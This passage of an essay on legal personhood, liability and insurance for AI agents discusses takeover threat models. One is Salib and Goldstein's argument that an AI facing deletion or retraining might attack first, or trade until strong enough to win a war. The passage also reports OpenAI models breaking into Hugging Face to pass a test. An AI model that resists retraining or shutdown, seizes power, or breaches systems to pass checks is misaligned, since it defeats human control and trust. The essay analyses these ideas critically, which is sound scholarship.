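He proposes three remedies to make limited liability for AI entities compatible with proper care. The first is to combine the liability of all entities under common control. The wholesaler's ten companies would then count as one, much as South African courts can treat the ships of one group. This would prevent splitting but would not affect the 1,000 separately owned entities.

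The second remedy, aimed at those entities, would make developers liable for harm from defects in their models and require them to hold capital to pay for it. A large AI company could probably find 100 million euros, but a university that publishes an open model could not, so Shavell's objection to minimum asset requirements applies here too. Courts would also have to separate defects in the model from mistakes in a customer's instructions.

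Third, Zucca wants lawmakers to judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether they keep entities solvent. A regulator could, for example, charge each of the 1,000 entities an extra 400 euros a year for using a model with the hidden flaw, and drop the charge once the developer had repaired it. But somebody would first have to find the flaw, or at least estimate how likely one is.

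The first two remedies group AI systems differently, one by owner and the other by model. A legislature could adopt both without making either group a legal person.

### Insurance that rewards care

People with few assets also have little reason to buy insurance. If Shavell's owner with 30,000 dollars insured against a loss of 100,000 dollars, seven-tenths of the premium would cover damages the owner could not have paid anyway. Many countries therefore make drivers buy insurance, and a legislature could do the same for the owners of AI agents.

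This makes owners more careful only if the insurer can check whether they have taken the precaution. In the example of the 10 million euro harm, a fair premium for full cover is 200,000 euros a year without the precaution and 100,000 with it. If the insurer can check, even the owner with 1 million will spend 60,000 on the precaution to save 100,000 on the premium. If it cannot, the premium is the same either way and nobody takes the precaution.

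Compulsory insurance can then weaken the incentive to take care. An uninsured owner with 7 million euros at stake would take the precaution because it saves 70,000 euros in expected damages, but a fully insured owner has no reason to. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, reaches the same conclusion about insurers who cannot observe care, and warns that such financial requirements can also keep people with few assets out of an activity.

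An AI agent is easier to inspect than a driver in some ways. An insurer can give it thousands of test cases before setting a premium, and can read its logs after an accident. But the operator can change the model or its instructions after testing, so the policy would have to require notice of changes and perhaps new tests.

Insurers have been cautious about AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, so a company's general liability policy may no longer cover what its chatbot does. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering specialist policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay if an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Such a policy might not have helped Air Canada, because its chatbot may have been unreliable from the start. An executive at the insurance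 broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that insurers could cope with a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not with one AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. If insurers will not cover shared defects, a law requiring that cover would in effect ban the AI systems it applied to.

Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, propose to raise the money from investors instead. Their model is the catastrophe bond, which pays high interest but costs investors some or all of their money if a disaster such as a hurricane strikes. The interest on an AI risk bond would depend on how much harm a system was likely to do and how predictably it behaved. For a bond that covered the 100 million euro flaw, investors would want at least 400,000 euros a year on top of ordinary interest. If the developer had to pay this, and investors could verify the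 repair, the developer would save money by removing the flaw for 100,000 euros. But there are no records for a flaw that has never appeared comparable to the many decades of weather records available to investors in hurricane bonds.

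## Which unit would hold rights

Insurance, bonds and reserve funds can pay victims whether or not an AI has rights. A legislature might still grant an AI either of two kinds of rights. Instrumental rights, such as the rights to own property, make contracts and sue, are useful to the people who deal with the AI. For example, a coffee roaster can safely give an A-corp credit because the A-corp owns money that a court can seize. Interest-based rights would protect an AI for its own sake, as the law protects a child, and they make sense only if things can go well or badly for the AI.

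The two reasons for giving rights can favour different parts of the same system. The wholesaler's A-corp is a sensible owner for 400,000 euros because it lasts, but a registered company has no feelings. If anything in the purchasing system could suffer, it might be a single copy working on an order, and that copy doesn't run long enough to use a bank account.

### Trading with an AI instead of fighting it

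In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that instrumental rights could prevent a violent conflict between humans and AIs. They imagine an AI that might escape human control and whose goals differ from its developer's. Under current law the AI is property, so the developer may delete or retrain it, and will want to if a more obedient model is available. Either would prevent the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to attack first.

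They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. If humans and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000 points. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Both therefore attack, and both end up worse off than if neither had. Threatening the AI with a fine or deletion does not help, because it already expects to lose everything.

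A right not to be deleted might not help either. The AI will submit to human control only if that brings it more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. Humans will insist on control only if that brings them more than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AI alone. A total value of 5,000 from control would be enough to satisfy both, but 3,999 would not. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since everything the AI gains from it is a loss to them.

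Trade is different because both sides gain. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes. Salib and Goldstein value each exchange at 3 points per side, so 1,667 exchanges give each side more than the 5,000 points it could have won by attacking. For this to work, the AI must be able to enforce its contracts, keep what it earns and sue anyone who damages it.

The calculation ignores impatience. Salib and Goldstein write in a footnote that accounting for it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed. That is true only if each exchange is worth almost as much to the AI as the one before. If each is worth 0.1 per cent less than the last, an endless series is worth only 3,000 points. The drop has to be below 0.06 per cent for trade to beat an attack. Larger exchanges would raise this limit, and the numbers are illustrative, but a sufficiently impatient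 AI would attack however long the trading could last.

Another objection is that humans may soon have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that a very capable AI could still gain from hiring people. An AI that wanted to find prime numbers might pay humans to look after its servers, even if it could do the job better, because its chips would be more useful searching for primes. Their argument depends on what the AI is short of. Humans do not need computer chips to live, but they do need energy, and an AI short of energy might prefer to take theirs.

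The AI could also trade peacefully until it was rich enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs from buying weapons or improving their own abilities without human oversight, and punish violations severely. A court could punish an AI that owns property by taking that property. But these rules have to work while the AI is still weak enough to punish. Salib and Goldstein also accept that an AI that could win a war with almost no losses would have no reason to trade.

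The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from humans. In one experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Nobody knows whether AIs would respond the same way.

The argument also requires an AI that lasts from one exchange to the next. An instance that shuts down after one order cannot collect the gains from 1,667 orders. Salib and Goldstein do not settle how to count AIs, but suggest that copies with identical goals that can coordinate are best described as one decision-maker. A registered agent entity would suit the argument better than a single instance because it lasts. But an A-corp's human owner can take the profits and dismiss the AI that manages it, so the AI would also need some money that the owner could not take back.

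### Persons the law creates and persons it recognises

Rights that an AI holds for its own sake need a different basis. Alexander and colleagues distinguish "fictional" legal persons, which the law creates, from beings that already exist and whose "legal identity" the law recognises. A company is a fictional person, so the legislature can choose its rights and a court can dissolve it. A baby exists before anyone registers the birth, and the state may not cancel the child's right to life or freedom from slavery for convenience.

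Alexander and colleagues would keep today's AI systems as property but tentatively favour legal identity for some future ones. Their argument is about keeping the law consistent and doesn't assume that any AI is conscious. People may want to marry companion robots, leave them money or set them free, and an object can't consent to a marriage or inherit a house. Creating a company to manage a robot's affairs would not solve this, because the robot itself would still be someone's property. The company would be separate from the robot, just as an art supply business is separate from the man who runs it.

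The argument from consistency is weaker than it looks, because a legislature can consistently refuse to let people marry robots, however many want to, just as it refuses to let them marry animals. The refusal becomes hard to defend only if the robots have interests of their own. Alexander and colleagues also point out that the law protects animals from cruelty while treating them as property, and could protect AI welfare the same way.

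Their distinction affects how copies are counted. If AIs were fictional persons, a legislature could decide that 10,000 copies made one person, and change the rule if it worked badly. With legal identity, it would have to find out how many beings there were. Alexander and colleagues suggest an "existence certificate" in place of a birth certificate, but leave open which copy of a model would receive it. If a state issued 10,000 certificates and later concluded that there had been only one being, it would have to cancel 9,999 of them, which legal identity is meant to prevent. Issuing only one certificate would leave 9,999 beings without protection if there were really 10,000.

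Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to have interests. Some think consciousness is enough, others require the capacity for pleasure or pain, and others base interests on desires or goals. A stored file computes nothing, so feelings would presumably arise only while a model is running, which favours the instance. Many copies might share a goal, so a theory based on goals could favour a larger group.

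### Ten thousand claimants overnight

Suppose the law guaranteed every instance one euro of computing power a day at public expense. An owner who started 10,000 instances this evening could claim 10,000 euros' worth tomorrow and 3.65 million over a year. If the right belonged to the model instead, all 10,000 instances together would receive one euro a day, or a hundredth of a cent each.

Giving every instance a vote would cause the same problem. If a candidate won a town election by 10,400 votes to 9,600, an owner could reverse the result with 801 copies, and 10,000 copies could decide most local elections.

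One vote per model would prevent this, but it would be unclear who should cast the vote if 6,000 copies preferred one candidate and 4,000 the other. In practice the developer might decide. Developers could also multiply models by fine-tuning them, though more slowly than they could multiply instances.

If registered agent entities held the right, the state could charge a fee for each one. But a budget of one euro a day is worth 365 euros a year, so owners would keep registering new entities as long as each one cost less than that.

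If the owner had to provide the computing power, running 10,000 instances would cost them 10,000 euros a day, which would give them a reason to start fewer. Copying causes the most trouble when the right is to a share of something limited, such as public money or political power. A ban on cruelty, by contrast, could protect 10,000 copies without weakening anyone else's protection.

Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs a right to copy themselves, because AIs could soon outnumber humans. They take no firm view on whether AIs should vote, but note that immigrants and foreign companies can have secure contracts without the vote. Alexander and colleagues warn that letting fictional persons vote would give extra votes to the people who control them. Legal identity would not automatically give an AI the vote, since states normally require citizenship as well.

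### What deletion would mean

Anthropic has already had to choose which part of an AI to preserve, and it chose the model. In November 2025 it committed to keeping the weights of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, without promising to act on them. Its reasons included safety and the possibility that models have morally relevant interests. The commitment gives models no legal rights, and it does not cover every conversation or the agents that customers have built.

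Whether storage is enough depends on what the model would want or need. Alexander and colleagues suggest that switching an AI off for a long time might not violate its right to continued existence, because someone can switch it on again. On that view, a stored model may have lost little. But Salib and Goldstein point out that a company forbidden to delete a model could give nearly all its computers to the successor and "starve" the old one. If the old model had unmet goals, indefinite storage might be little better for it than deletion.

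Preserving an instance would require keeping its conversation as well as the model's weights. Keeping the conversation could conflict with the privacy of the person who took part in it, since EU law often lets people have their personal data erased. An agent entity would also need its memory and credentials, but it could survive the loss of its original model.

If the wholesaler moved all 200 purchasing agents to another developer's model and deleted their old conversations, the A-corp would still have its money and contracts, and its entry in the company register would be unchanged. The first developer might still have the weights. But if each conversation had supported a being with interests, 200 such beings would be gone.

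### Duties without rights

A legislature could also give AIs duties but no rights, as Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break important laws, even when their principals tell them to, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. The law would impose duties on the agents directly but need not make them full legal persons. The number of agents would then matter less, because 10,000 copies without rights would have no claim to 10,000 budgets or votes.

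Salib and Goldstein doubt that penalties can deter an AI that has nothing to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues rely mainly on training, so that the agent complies without the threat of a fine. Their proposal is simpler if the training works, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face to pass a test, so developers cannot yet count on it. If the agents had interests, the proposal would also face a moral objection, because enslaved people in the American South likewise had duties and few rights.

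Nadia Banteka, who studied the case law on artificial persons, proposes an "inverted" scale, on which more autonomous, aware or intentional AIs receive fewer rights and obligations. *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models*, an online essay that spells her name differently, explains the reasoning with two attacks on a power grid. A chatbot tells a user how to cause the first blackout, and an autonomous AI causes the second without being asked. If greater autonomy brought fuller personhood, and personhood shielded the developer, the developer might have to pay for the blackout the chatbot helped cause but not for the autonomous attack. Developers would then have a reason to release the AIs they were least able to control, which Banteka's scale avoids by keeping them liable for those AIs.

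The essay objects that the scale does not determine who pays if the developer is bankrupt, unknown or itself an AI. The scale also leaves out any moral claim the AI might have, which might be stronger for a more aware AI than for a simple chatbot. Banteka would restrict rights for the kind of AI that Salib and Goldstein most want to trade with, but the two positions conflict less if the law separates the AI's property from the developer's liability. An autonomous agent could own money and make contracts while its developer remained liable for all the harm it did.

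Regulators would also need to assess the whole agent entity, including its tools and permissions, rather than just the model, before placing it on the scale. The same weights may only answer questions in one deployment but control payments for months in another.

### Whether rights let people off

Others would give AIs no rights. Pope Leo XIV warned in October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility.

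*Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, argues that people grant legal standing to serve their own values. The law professor Christopher Stone proposed rights for rivers and trees in 1972 so that people could defend the environment in court. Recent arguments for AI personhood often start instead from how people already treat chatbots. The essay warns that people easily mistake an unpredictable answer for evidence of a will. This is a good reason not to infer an AI's interests from conversation alone, but it does not rule out instrumental rights, which also serve human purposes.

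Alexander and colleagues answer the worry about responsibility by noting that employers can be liable for what their employees do, even though employees are persons too. A legislature could apply the same rule to AI developers and users. The Pope's concern is strongest when a right comes with limited liability, and much weaker for a rule against deleting a model's weights, since a company that has to keep the weights can still be liable for everything the model did.
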